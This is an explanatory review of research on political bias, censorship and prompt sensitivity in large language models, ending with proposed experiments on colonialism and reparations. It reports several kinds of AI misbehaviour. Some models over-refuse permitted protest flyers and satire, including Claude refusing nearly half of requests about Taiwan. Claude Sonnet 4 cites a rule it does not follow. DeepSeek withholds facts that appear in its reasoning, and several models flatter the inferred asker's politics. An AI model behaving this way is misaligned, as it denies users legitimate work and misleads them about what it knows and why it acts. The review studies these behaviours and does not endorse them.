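Removing a restriction can show whether a model lacks information or has learned to withhold it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek's final answers with the reasoning it generates beforehand. On sensitive subjects, the answers left out facts that the researchers could sometimes recover from the reasoning. A fact that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer must have survived any filtering of the training data.

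Developers outside China have also retrained DeepSeek to answer questions it had refused, and the retrained models generally answered them. Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, which suggests that much of the knowledge remained from pretraining, though the new examples may have supplied some of the missing facts. A stricter test would ask about censored events that the examples didn't mention. If the model described those events correctly, post-training had hidden the knowledge, but if it invented answers, as the model asked about Liu Xiaobo did, the corpus probably lacked the information.

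Some restrictions may affect what a model emphasises instead of what it omits. The guidelines that Qwen3 described to the China Media Project's researchers included an instruction to stress China's achievements. Such an instruction could change the framing of many answers without causing any refusals. Its effect would also be easy to mistake for the influence of state-coordinated media, which also stresses achievements.

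However, Qwen3 may have invented the instruction. The Oversight Board found models citing rules they did not follow. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a protest flyer about Turkey's president, saying it could not target any political figure "regardless of country", but it made all five flyers the Board requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Qwen3 might likewise be describing a pattern in its training rather than a written rule. Comparing how often it volunteers a country's achievements when asked about China and about other countries would at least show whether it behaves as if the instruction existed.

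### Why DeepSeek favours China in both languages

When Waight's team reran their audit with current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Comparing one model's answers in the two languages would not show how it differs from other models.

For *Cross-Model Audit*, the team therefore also compared nine models answering in the same language. They reused the 828 prompts about six countries and treated each model in each language as a separate competitor. Two LLM judges chose the more favourable answer in each pair. The team then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a method also used to rank chess players, which gives each competitor a strength s such that

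probability that A is chosen over B = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

If A has a strength of 6 and B a strength of 2, judges should choose A's answer 75% of the time. Comparing each model's Chinese answers with its English answers links the results in the two languages, so all 18 competitors appear on one scale for each country.

The team compared each model directly with only two others in the same language and inferred the rest of the ranking from those results. They also dropped any prompt that a model refused in either language, so the ranking leaves out refusals, which Pan and Xu measured.

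This slant goes beyond reluctance to discuss sensitive subjects. Spot checks of DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers found official expressions such as "whole-process people's democracy", the Chinese government's name for its political system. The model could have learned this phrase during pretraining, since Chinese state media also publish in English. But American developers train on many of the same English web pages, and their models rank lower on this slant. DeepSeek must have given such text more weight in its corpus, taught the model to use it in post-training, or both.

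Comparing DeepSeek's base and finished models would help separate these possibilities. The closest evidence is Bladon and Bent's finding that Qwen 2.5 became strongly favourable to China only after post-training. Chinese and American models also give very similar answers to moral questions on which the Chinese government enforces no official line. Both findings suggest that deliberate control accounts for much of the difference on China, but neither shows how much it accounts for in DeepSeek.

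### Why American models avoid criticising some leaders

In August 2026, news reports described American models as reluctant to criticise authoritarian leaders. Osmonbekov's *Fortune* article *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (2026) presented this finding alongside Waight and colleagues' research on state media, but noted that neither study showed deliberate manipulation by Beijing. *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, went further, stating that the bias "arises from the training data and model behavior".

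The finding comes from the same Oversight Board study, which AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) covered on its release in July. The Board asked eight American models and the two from DeepSeek for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) do not.

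On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones. They differed widely, as shown here for the eight models whose figures the Board gives in its text.

| Model | Refusals, permissive countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
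| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

On this measure, the Chinese models were similar to several American ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused more often than either group. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where Anthropic, Google and Meta had no legal duty to protect Thailand's king. A high refusal rate therefore does not show that a government required the refusals.

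The Board says it cannot determine the cause. Suzor, a Board member who worked on the study, makes the same point in *An Export We Don't Want* and adds that inadequate checks by companies could explain many of the effects. Still, the Board suggests that models may learn relatively weak associations from their training data, and that the more consistent behaviour probably comes from alignment, a part of post-training that has a much stronger influence.

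Several of its results support that view. Google's two models behaved very differently, although Google probably trained them on much of the same text. The models also refused flyers more often than limericks, which suggests caution about helping with a protest. When models advised against protesting in a restrictive country, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the permissive countries. Training a model to protect users from harm could produce this pattern even if the company didn't intend to protect any government.

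Training data may still determine where the caution applies. A model has to know about Thai law to treat a flyer about Thailand's king as risky, and Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned that law in almost every request about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive countries. Taiwan does not punish such criticism, so the model was not simply applying local law. It may have learned from its training data that Taiwan is a sensitive subject, and post-training may have taught it to avoid sensitive subjects.

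State propaganda is a less likely cause of these refusals. A model that had learned a government's view of itself should recommend supporting that government. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, but when the Board asked whether to support the Chinese Communist Party, it answered no and cited human rights abuses in Xinjiang and Tibet.

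## Can prompts and retrieved documents produce the differences by themselves?

Whether Llama 4 Maverick would criticise China's leadership depended on what the Oversight Board asked it to do. A sceptic could conclude that models have no worldview for training data to explain, because each answer depends on the request. Researchers who had worded their requests differently would then have reported different political views.

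The way models generate text makes this plausible. The probability that a model gives an answer y is

p(y | s, d, q; θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, s for the system prompt, d for any retrieved documents and q for the user's question. Changing s, d or q can change the answer while the weights stay the same.

If two models receive the same text and answer differently, the text alone can't be the cause. But the format of the question could still create a misleading difference, for example if one model tends to choose the first option on a list and the other the last.

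### Forced choices and the order of options

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues criticised the common practice of giving models the political compass test. The test offers four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and researchers usually made models pick one. According to Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin's summary of the work in *Navigating the Political Compass* (2025), models that did not have to pick an option declined to give an opinion or argued for several options. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) distinguished political bias from a political worldview and found that models differed substantially in how reliable their answers were.

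A forced choice can give a political position even to a model that ignores the questions. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues worked out the test's scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers. They found that always picking the first option, "strongly disagree", would give a score of about 0 on the economic scale but +4.36 on the social scale, which is clearly authoritarian. The economic statements cancel out because half point each way, but 31 of the 43 social statements point the same way.

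To remove this effect, the team tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with the options and their labels in both orders and averaged the results. After averaging, a model that ignores the statements scores close to zero, which can look like moderation. The smallest Gemma model scored near zero, but its individual answers pointed left or right no more consistently than chance. About 70% of the largest Gemma model's answers pointed in a left-wing or libertarian direction.

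Trivial changes to how a question is presented can also make a model look as if it came from a different country. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation across the 15 countries in the surveys.

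Adding a neutral option can remove a finding. When Khan and colleagues made GPT-4o choose which country's lives it valued more, its answers ranked the 11 countries tested. It chose "no preference" in every comparison once they added that option. This does not show that GPT-4o is impartial, because post-training may have taught it to avoid such comparisons, and it might still favour one country in a task that requires a choice.

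Written answers avoid option-order effects, but they can produce different results from a direct choice. Debevc and colleagues had models write a reply before choosing the option that matched it. Average scores moved 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points in a libertarian direction, although either shift could be due to chance. When Qwen models also reasoned at length first, the shifts were 1.91 and 1.54 points. These comparisons used only 12 matching prompts per model, so they are better evidence that the format can affect scores than of the size of the effect.

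### What averaging can fix

Averaging over many prompts can make up for the large effect of wording that Amayuelas and colleagues found. If the 88% of the variation within each combination of model, language and topic is independent from passage to passage, the systematic share of the variation in an average of n passages is

12 / (12 + 88/n).

The share is 12% for one passage, 58% for ten and 93% for a hundred. A single answer is therefore mostly noise as a measure of a model's politics, but an average over a hundred prompts can be quite reliable.

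The team also compared how far different changes moved the neutral point. Changing the language moved it by 0.284 units, replacing a neutral phrase with a near-synonym (such as "about" with "regarding") moved it by 0.163, and changing the model moved it by only 0.085. A small change in wording can therefore have a larger effect than a change of model, though it had a smaller effect than a change of language.

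The effect of language was also similar across developers. The average pattern across ten models predicted the pattern in the eleventh, with a correlation of 0.61. Random differences would not be predictable from other models. However, every model received the same translated phrases, so a consistent difference in meaning between two translations could have affected all of them.

Larger models may be less sensitive to wording. *MillStone* (2025), which tests how arguments in a prompt affect a model's stance, cites 2024 research that found that models with at least 34 billion parameters were fairly consistent across paraphrases, languages and types of question.

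Averaging a model's answers over many versions of a prompt removes only the effects of features that vary between versions. If every version sounds like a survey, the average will still measure how the model answers surveys, even with a thousand versions.

### The task and the person asking

The task a model is performing when it makes a choice can affect that choice more than the wording of the prompt does. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to choose between two countries at a time while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task at all. In Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly changed the choices in 37% of tests. Paraphrasing the prompt did so in 10%, and changing the randomness of the output did so in 5%.

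When asked which of two countries was more democratic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made significantly different choices between the tasks in eight of the ten possible pairs. Asking with no task was not neutral either, because it made all five models more favourable to the Global North than they were on average. Writing a video blog script made them more favourable to the Global South.

A second experiment suggests that broad priorities are more stable. Models chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, such as receiving money, saving a life or preventing a nuclear war, and the researchers calculated how much of one outcome a model would exchange for another. For a typical pair, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. But the overall ranking of the outcomes barely changed (the average correlation between contexts was 0.96). The study used only English and did not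 test views on policy, so it can't show whether political stances are equally stable.

Telling a model who is asking can reverse its apparent politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 American survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. They varied only a short introduction in which the asker described themselves.

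| Description of the person asking | Share of answers closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Introducing the asker as an academic who studied AI changed the share by no more than 5 percentage points. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models already assume a left-leaning researcher is asking. When they asked the models what answer the asker wanted to hear, without describing the asker, the models named the Democratic option 75% of the time. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the likely asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic.

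This evidence has another possible explanation. A model that leans left for other reasons might also choose a left-wing answer when guessing which answer a stranger wants. Introducing the user as an academic might have had little effect because the introduction doesn't mention politics, not because the models had already assumed the user was an academic.

The researchers also point out that models that started further left moved further right for a conservative, with a correlation of 0.80. Some of that correlation is built into the calculation, because each model's movement is measured from its starting score. If every model ended up at the same point, those that started further left would have moved further.

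The experiment shows that one sentence can change a model's answers by more than most models differ from each other. But it does not explain the gap between Chinese and American models, because the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and the American model GPT-5 reacted most strongly, and both ended up at 14% to 15%. If both models adapt to the user in much the same way, that adaptation cannot by itself explain why they answer the same question about China differently.

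### Prompt language and assigned nationality

A language might affect a model's answers simply by suggesting a nationality. Helwe and colleagues compared the effects of language and nationality by giving the political compass test to 15 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. Their comparison covered the 50 most populous countries and their 33 official languages.

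In one condition, the researchers asked every question in English but began with a phrase such as "As a French citizen". In a second, they translated the questions and assigned no nationality. In a third, they assigned a nationality and asked the questions in one of that country's languages. They excluded a language if a model could not translate a text into it and back without changing the meaning. They collected up to five valid answers to each statement and used the most common one.

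They then measured how far apart each model's results were within a condition. If a model's score in version i is (xᵢ, yᵢ) and its average score is (x̄, ȳ), the spread is the average of

√[(xᵢ − x̄)² + (yᵢ − ȳ)²].

On both scales, which run from −10 to 10, negative scores are left-wing or libertarian.

| What varied | Average spread | Average economic score | Average social score |
|---|---|---|---|
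| Nationality, in English | 1.24 | −3.14 | −3.21 |
| Language | 3.15 | −1.24 | −1.93 |
| Nationality and language | 3.00 | −2.01 | −2.40 |

The spread was larger for language than for nationality in all 15 models. Adding a nationality to the matching language did not increase the spread. This is evidence against the idea that language matters only because it signals a nationality for the model to imitate.

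However, the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of language. Changing the nationality alters one or two words, while changing the language rewrites the whole question, so some of the larger spread comes from the new wording. The average scores also moved towards the centre when the researchers translated the questions. The models may have expressed more moderate views, but the scores would also move this way if the models understood the statements less well.

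The Thai results show that a score can be misleading. Every model answered "strongly disagree" to all the statements in Thai, which Helwe and colleagues think could be due to poor translation. Under the formula that Debevc's team worked out, those answers give an authoritarian score of about 4.36, more than 6 points from the average position in the language condition. But removing one such result from the 24 languages that a typical model completed would reduce the average spread only from 3.15 to about 3.0.

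Debevc and colleagues averaged over many wordings and found a smaller language effect. Across 14 languages, it was often 0.5 to 0.8 points on each scale, which corresponds to an average spread of roughly 0.6 to 1 point. The two studies used different models, and Debevc's team counted the probability of every option instead of only the most common answer, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that language has a real effect, but one considerably smaller than 3 points.

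The nationality condition also does not rule out that models adapt their answers to please the user. "As a French citizen" tells the model to answer as a French person, while Törnberg and Schimmel's introductions describe the person asking. A model could be poor at imitating people from China but still adapt its answers to a Chinese user. To test this, researchers could ask about the Chinese government in Chinese and English, stating in both versions that the user lives in Toronto. If the answers in Chinese remained more favourable, assumptions about the user's location would be an unlikely cause.

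### Adding state media to the prompt

Besides counting state media articles in web corpora, Li and colleagues tested how a model answers when given such articles first. They asked 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in English and in the languages of the countries that claim the territory.

For each question, a program searched for the articles with the most similar meaning and added them to the prompt. In one version, it searched only outlets from the country associated with the question's language, so a question in Russian came with articles from Russian state media. In another, it searched outlets from every country that claimed the territory. The team also compared articles in a country's own language with its English articles, which are mainly for foreign readers. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B.

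The researchers compared the models' answers with Wikipedia's account of who controls each territory. They measured geopolitical bias as the relative difference between how often answers in the controlling country's language matched Wikipedia and how often answers in the other claimants' languages did. If those rates were 80% and 40%, the difference would be 100%.

English articles from the country associated with the question's language had the largest effect. They raised the difference to more than 100% for Llama and Command-R, so those models were more than twice as likely to agree with Wikipedia in the controlling country's language. Li and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards each country's claims, but the measure is indirect. It shows how far answers diverged between languages, not how many changed to favour the country whose articles the model was given.

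English articles had more influence than articles in the language of the question. The researchers suggest that governments write more polarising articles for foreign readers, and that models may adopt a position more readily when it is written in English. They did not separate these possible causes. The English articles might also discuss territorial disputes more often, which would give the search program more relevant passages to choose from. Translating the same articles into the language of each question would show whether English itself matters.

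Articles from all the claimants made every model's answers more consistent across languages than articles from one country did. But they did not make the answers more accurate, as measured by agreement with Wikipedia. State media articles reduced agreement in 8 of 16 tests and increased it in only 2. Retrieving Wikipedia articles increased agreement in 7 of 8 tests, but this result is partly circular because Wikipedia was also the answer key.

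### Live search and system prompts

A chatbot with a search tool can give answers that its weights alone would not produce. The service turns the user's question into a search query, receives a ranked list of pages and adds passages from some of them to the prompt. A query in Chinese may return mostly pages in Chinese, and an independent newspaper that blocks the search program will not appear. The results also change over time, so the same model can give different answers to the same question a week apart.

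Search can hide a political slant as well as create one. If a model's weights favour one side of a dispute but the search returns good articles from both, the answer may be balanced. An audit of chatbots with search tools, such as the one by Dragomir and colleagues, measures the combined effect of the model and the search results. To separate the two, researchers would need to ask the same model the same questions with search off and on, and save the documents it retrieved.

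A system prompt can have an even more direct effect. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's prompt without authorisation, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had not retrained the model, so the instruction alone had changed its political output.

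People noticed the change to Grok because its replies had nothing to do with their questions. A subtler instruction, such as the one described in Qwen3's output, would be harder to detect.

DeepSeek's models still favoured China's leaders and institutions when the Oversight Board used them outside the company's own service, so hidden instructions do not explain every difference.

### Which gaps survive different prompts?

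The gap between Chinese and American models on China is too consistent to be an accident of how the prompts were worded. DeepSeek-R1 gave a more favourable answer than GPT-4o to 99% of Waight and colleagues' prompts about China. Both models wrote open-ended answers, so a preference for the first or last option in a list could not have caused the gap.

The gap between Chinese and English answers about China also persists across different questions, appearing with both the researchers' own prompts and prompts from real users. However, rewording the questions cannot rule out the possibility that models answer differently because they guess where the user is, since every prompt in Chinese hints at a location.

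The experiment with scripted news addresses the sceptic's objection most directly. The copies of the model received identical prompts, so the differences between their answers must have come from the documents they were trained on.

Smaller differences are less reliable. A one-point gap between two models on the political compass could disappear if researchers changed the order of the options or let the models write freely. The exact size of a gap also depends on the task, even if its direction stays the same.

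### What a prompt can draw on

Even when a prompt causes a difference, the model needs information to respond to the prompt. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. On this account, telling a model that the user is a conservative Republican changes its answers because the model has already learned what conservative Republicans tend to believe and how people talk to them.

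Prompts can produce some political positions more easily than others. Debevc and colleagues moved one Gemma model's economic score from −2.73 to −7.42 by telling it to answer as a Marxist, and to +6.94 by telling it to support free markets. But when they asked models to be both left-wing and authoritarian, 74% of the economic answers moved in the intended direction but only 48% of the social ones did, no better than chance. The training data may have contained few examples of that combination, or post-training may have discouraged authoritarian answers. *POW* (2025) also found that most of its models failed or refused to argue for authoritarian positions.

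Models were also poor at imitating national opinion. Khan and colleagues told them to answer as people from 15 countries would, and compared their answers with real surveys. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the survey answers as the countries' answers were from one another. The ratio fell to 1.94 with a prompt that the researchers had optimised using examples of real survey answers. The examples may have supplied information that the models had not learned or could not otherwise use.

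To take an extreme case, a model trained only on books from before 1914 could not give an informed defense of NATO's intervention in Kosovo, even if told to, because its training data would mention neither NATO nor the intervention. Adding a history of the conflict to the prompt would supply the missing facts, but the model's answer would then depend heavily on who wrote that history.

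## What is known about colonialism and reparations?

Histories of colonial rule differ depending on who wrote them, and governments disagree about what former colonial powers owe today. This makes the subject a useful test of whether models' answers follow their training text. Researchers need to know what each side argues to recognise a national framing in an answer.

### What supporters and opponents argue

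Reparations are measures to repair a past wrong, and payments are only one kind. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration of the Trafficking of Enslaved Africans and Racialized Chattel Enslavement* (2026), a non-binding resolution, calls on states to discuss a formal apology, the return of what was taken, compensation, rehabilitation, guarantees against repetition, and changes to laws and services to address racism. It also calls for the return of cultural property and national archives free of charge. The paragraphs that make these calls do not set a sum or name the states that should pay.

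The resolution is mainly about slavery. It also attributes lasting suffering to colonialism, but uses the phrase "gravest crime against humanity" only for the trafficking and enslavement of Africans. In February 2025, the African Union classed colonisation, too, as a crime against humanity and as genocide against the peoples of Africa. Someone could support reparations for slavery but not for colonial rule, so researchers would need to ask about them separately.

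Supporters of reparations for colonialism argue that states must make full reparation for acts that break international law, and that no time limit applies to crimes against humanity. They add that colonialism's effects continue today as racial inequality and underdevelopment, and that other groups have received redress for grave crimes.

According to Fortune (2026), the European Union's representative objected to applying international rules to a time when they did not exist, and to wording that implied "a hierarchy among atrocity crimes". The dispute over retroactive law depends partly on whose law counted. An opponent could argue that slavery was legal where it took place, because European empires had laws that treated enslaved Africans as property, such as the Barbados Slave Code of 1661 and France's Code Noir of 1685. The resolution cites these laws as part of the wrong, and also cites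 a West African charter of 1235 that recognised a right to life.

People also disagree about whether responsibility passes between generations. Opponents often argue that today's taxpayers did not commit these wrongs and that the direct victims are dead. Supporters reply that a state remains responsible for its past acts, just as it does for old debts. Ghana led the resolution, and its foreign minister said it was not about "apportioning blame across generations or nations" (PassBlue, *A UN Resolution Urging Reparatory Justice Wins Backing Without Western Support*, 2026). Even people who accept the principle may disagree about the amount, because nobody knows how rich Africa or Europe would be today without slavery and colonial rule.

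### How governments voted

On 25 March 2026, 123 states voted for the resolution, 3 voted against it and 52 abstained, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. The three opponents were Argentina, Israel and the United States (UN News, *UN resolution urges reparations for slavery’s ‘historical wrongs’*, 2026). All 27 members of the European Union abstained, and Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the United Kingdom did too.

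Pulse Ghana's *How all the 178 countries voted on Ghana’s UN slavery resolution* lists China and Russia among 136 supporters. That is 13 more supporters than the official count, so the list is not reliable evidence of how either country voted.

The votes are only a rough guide to how each country would frame the issue. A government that abstained may condemn slavery but reject a legal duty to pay reparations. A model's answer that did both would resemble the European Union's position, while one that stressed lasting harm and a continuing duty would resemble the African states'.

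Criticism of Western power does not reliably indicate a Chinese or Russian framing. The United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, records the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, calling for "reparatory justice" and for affected countries to have equal influence in global finance and the UN Security Council. Guterres is a former prime minister of Portugal, which abstained from the vote.

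### ChatGPT and DeepSeek on obstacles to development

Three small studies of chatbots come close to this subject, but none asked about reparations directly or examined training text. In *Resisting neo-colonialism*, Geray and Etike (2026) asked DeepSeek and the free and paid versions of ChatGPT what prevents "Southern countries", meaning the poorer countries of the Global South, from developing like Northern ones. They put the question to each chatbot once, in February 2025, and scored the answers themselves.

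| | DeepSeek | ChatGPT (paid) | ChatGPT (free) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 516 words | 470 words | 353 words |
| Colonial history | "Imposed economic structures and arbitrarily drawn borders" | Colonialism destroyed economic and political structures | "Long-term effects and structural disadvantages" |
| International power | The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Trade Organization favour the North | Powerful states and their companies exploit the South | The South is weak in negotiations over technology |
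| Remedies in the conclusion | Postpone debts and reform international institutions | Regional cooperation, education and good governance | Similar to the paid version |
| Average score | 7.8 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

DeepSeek put more blame on the North, while ChatGPT mostly proposed remedies for Southern countries to carry out. However, the scores are a poor measure of national bias. Geray and Etike gave higher marks to answers that examined colonialism, debt, unequal trade and multinational companies, which are the causes that critical theories of development emphasise. The longest answer also scored highest and the shortest lowest, and a longer answer has room for more causes.

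The two versions of ChatGPT, from the same American company, differed by 2.3 points, while the better-scoring paid version differed from China's DeepSeek by only 1.2. DeepSeek's call to reform international institutions also resembles Guterres's, so it does not necessarily reflect Chinese policy.

Geray and Etike attribute the differences to the companies' ownership, data and political position, but one answer from each product cannot separate these causes from one another or from chance. They also do not report the language of the prompt. They translated their article with help from DeepL and ChatGPT, so some quoted phrases may not be the chatbots' exact words. They write in one passage that ChatGPT did not name the World Bank or the IMF, but in another that the free version gave both an active role.

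### Nordic colonialism in three languages

Pelevina and Mervaala (2026), in *Whose story wins?*, asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mistral's chatbot to name "the most central colonialist actors" in the Nordic countries or the Arctic. They used two versions of the question, one beginning with "Historically", in Finnish, Swedish and English. This gave 18 combinations of chatbot, language and wording, but they do not report how many answers they collected for each.

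All three chatbots described colonialism as both historical and continuing. They mostly named states and the Lutheran church, and sometimes mining companies. They associated Norway, Sweden and Finland with the forced assimilation of the Sámi, an Indigenous people of the far north. ChatGPT sometimes added that the Nordic countries were "not major global actors". Mistral referred vaguely to "long-lasting consequences". DeepSeek gave the most detail and was the only one to mention groups that had resisted. Even so, the answers largely left out Indigenous peoples' perspectives.

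Pelevina and Mervaala conclude that DeepSeek tends to include more history whatever the subject, so its extra detail on Western colonialism may not reflect a Chinese framing. It also gave the longest history of Nordic peacemaking, going back to the Vikings. The same tendency might explain some of the detail in its answer to Geray and Etike. An official Chinese position was much easier to see in DeepSeek's answers about NATO, which sometimes consisted of a standard statement, occasionally in Chinese.

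The wording of the questions limits what the study can show about causes. Asking for the main colonialist actors implies that there were some, so even a model with no consistent view of colonialism would probably list them. The chatbots' answers to other questions also followed the wording. When the researchers asked how NATO improves the security of Indigenous peoples, Mistral answered in Finnish that NATO's presence could help protect their traditional livelihoods. When they asked how NATO undermines that security, most answers described risks to the environment and to Indigenous cultures.

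Pelevina and Mervaala take the critical content on colonialism as a sign that the models were trained on many sources, including recent scholarship. That content could also have come from web searches, since some answers cited sources ranging from newspapers to Reddit. Answers in different languages named different colonial actors and listed them in different orders, but without counts or repeated answers we can't tell whether the differences were consistent.

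### African thinkers missing from answers about Africa

In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) examined what chatbots leave out. Between September 2025 and February 2026, they ran 112 prompts on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Microsoft's Copilot. Most asked for stories about characters with names common in southern Africa, but 16 were about development. For these, they asked each chatbot four questions, such as "How can African countries achieve development?"

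The answers mostly listed standard development measures, and policies such as better infrastructure and governance. ChatGPT's output described terms such as "underdeveloped" as problematic but continued to use them. None presented the theory that colonial extraction caused underdevelopment, which the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney set out in 1972. None named the Egyptian economist Samir Amin or the anti-colonial writer Frantz Fanon. One answer from Claude mentioned Dambisa Moyo, a Zambian economist who criticises aid, but only to note that people disagree about aid.

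McKenna and Tshuma suggest that this tradition makes up too little of the training data to appear in the answers. They also write that the models can produce text about African thinkers when asked, so the models must have learned something about them. The models could still fail to bring these thinkers up unprompted because the training data rarely mentions them. Post-training could have the same effect if it rewarded short lists of widely accepted policies. The four chatbots' answers about aid had almost the same structure, which fits either explanation.

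The study also lacks a comparison with Western thinkers. Short answers to general questions may not name any scholars, in which case Rodney's absence would say little about Africa in particular. Sixteen answers are also too few to show that an omission is nearly universal. If a chatbot named Rodney in a share r of its answers, the probability that he would not appear in 16 independent answers is

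(1 − r)¹⁶.

If chatbots named him in 17% of answers, or about one in six, the probability of this result would still be 5%, so the result is compatible with that rate. All four chatbots are American, so the study cannot show whether the omission is specific to American models.

### Measuring reparations in web text

A stronger test would first measure the views in the training text, then check whether the models' answers match them. English, French and Portuguese are useful for this because people in both former colonial powers and former colonies write in them. Swahili would add a language of East African countries that Britain and Germany colonised, and Chinese would add a language whose web text is under heavy state control.

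Researchers would first collect pages about reparations in all five languages, preferably from the published corpus of the model they planned to test, or otherwise from open collections such as FineWeb and FineWeb-2. A simple word search would return many irrelevant pages, because the French word *réparations* also means repairs and the Swahili word *fidia* can refer to any compensation. One Chinese term, *peikuan*, brings to mind the indemnities that foreign powers imposed on China. Native speakers would therefore need to check the results.

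They would then label each page's stance on apologies, returning artefacts and paying compensation separately, because a writer may support one and oppose another. They could reuse Ceron and colleagues' stance score, which runs from −1 if every page is opposed to 1 if every page is in favour. In an invented example, 300 French pages support compensation and 500 oppose it, for a score of −0.25, while 60 Swahili pages support it and 20 oppose it, for a score of 0.5. To measure framing, researchers would also record whether each page mentions lasting harm, retroactive law or the responsibility of local elites.

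They would also need to record who published each page. For example, RT Brasil's *EUA, Ucrânia e países da UE votam em peso contra resolução* (2026) is a Portuguese-language report about a UN vote in October on ending modern colonialism. It gives the result as 85 in favour, 49 against and 23 abstentions. RT Brasil is a Russian state outlet, so counting the article as Brazilian or Portuguese opinion would be a mistake.

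### Testing the models

The next step would be to compare the base and post-trained versions of an open model in each language. Researchers could give both versions the beginning of a sentence and compare two possible endings:

support = log p(ending in favour) − log p(ending against).

They would average this over many pairs of similar length. They would also collect written answers from the post-trained version, with web search turned off, and include simple true-or-false statements to check that its Swahili comprehension was good enough.

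The number of answers matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% support, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 390

independent answers in each language, spread over many wordings.

Finally, researchers would continue pretraining separate copies of the base model on pages for reparations, pages against them and neutral pages about the subject. The pages for and against would need to match in language, date, length, type of publication and the remedies they discuss. The neutral pages would show the effect of simply training on more text about the subject. Researchers would mix each set with ordinary web text to make the training more realistic. Every copy would then receive the same post-training and answer the same questions in all five languages.

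| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text creates the gap | The base model is more supportive in languages whose web text is more supportive, and the gap remains after post-training. Copies trained on opposing sets still differ after post-training. |
| Post-training creates the gap | The base model's answers differ little between languages, and the gap appears after post-training. Copies trained on opposing sets end up giving similar answers. |
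| Post-training amplifies the gap | The base model already has a small gap in the same direction as the web text, and post-training makes it larger. |
| The model adapts to the user | Answers change when the user claims to live in Lisbon or Luanda, even if both questions are in Portuguese. |
| The model understands one language poorly | It also struggles to separate true statements from false ones in that language. |

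More than one explanation could be correct. The experiment could also give a rough estimate of how much of a gap the text explains. Suppose the reparations pages in two training mixes differ by 0.5 on the stance score, and the resulting models differ by 10 percentage points in their support for compensation. The French and Swahili pages in the earlier example differ by 0.75, so if the effect is proportional, they would produce a 15-point gap. If the original model's answers differed by 20 points, the text would explain about three quarters of the gap.

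That estimate would probably be too high, because Tice and colleagues found that text near the end of training has more influence per token. The effect could also differ between French and Swahili. Researchers could check for the first problem by adding the same pages earlier in training, although this would cost much more.

To study differences by origin, researchers would repeat the comparison with base and post-trained models from China, the United States and France, and ask about several empires. A model with a general anti-colonial view should apply similar standards to Britain in Kenya, France in Algeria, Japan in Korea, and China in Tibet, where critics describe Chinese rule as colonial. A model with a national framing would be more lenient towards the country where it was developed. If a Chinese base model's answers treated all four cases alike and the post-trained version's answers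 made an exception for Tibet, the exception would have come from post-training. If the base model's answers already made that exception, the more likely source would be the pretraining corpus, including any filtering the developer did to comply with Chinese law.
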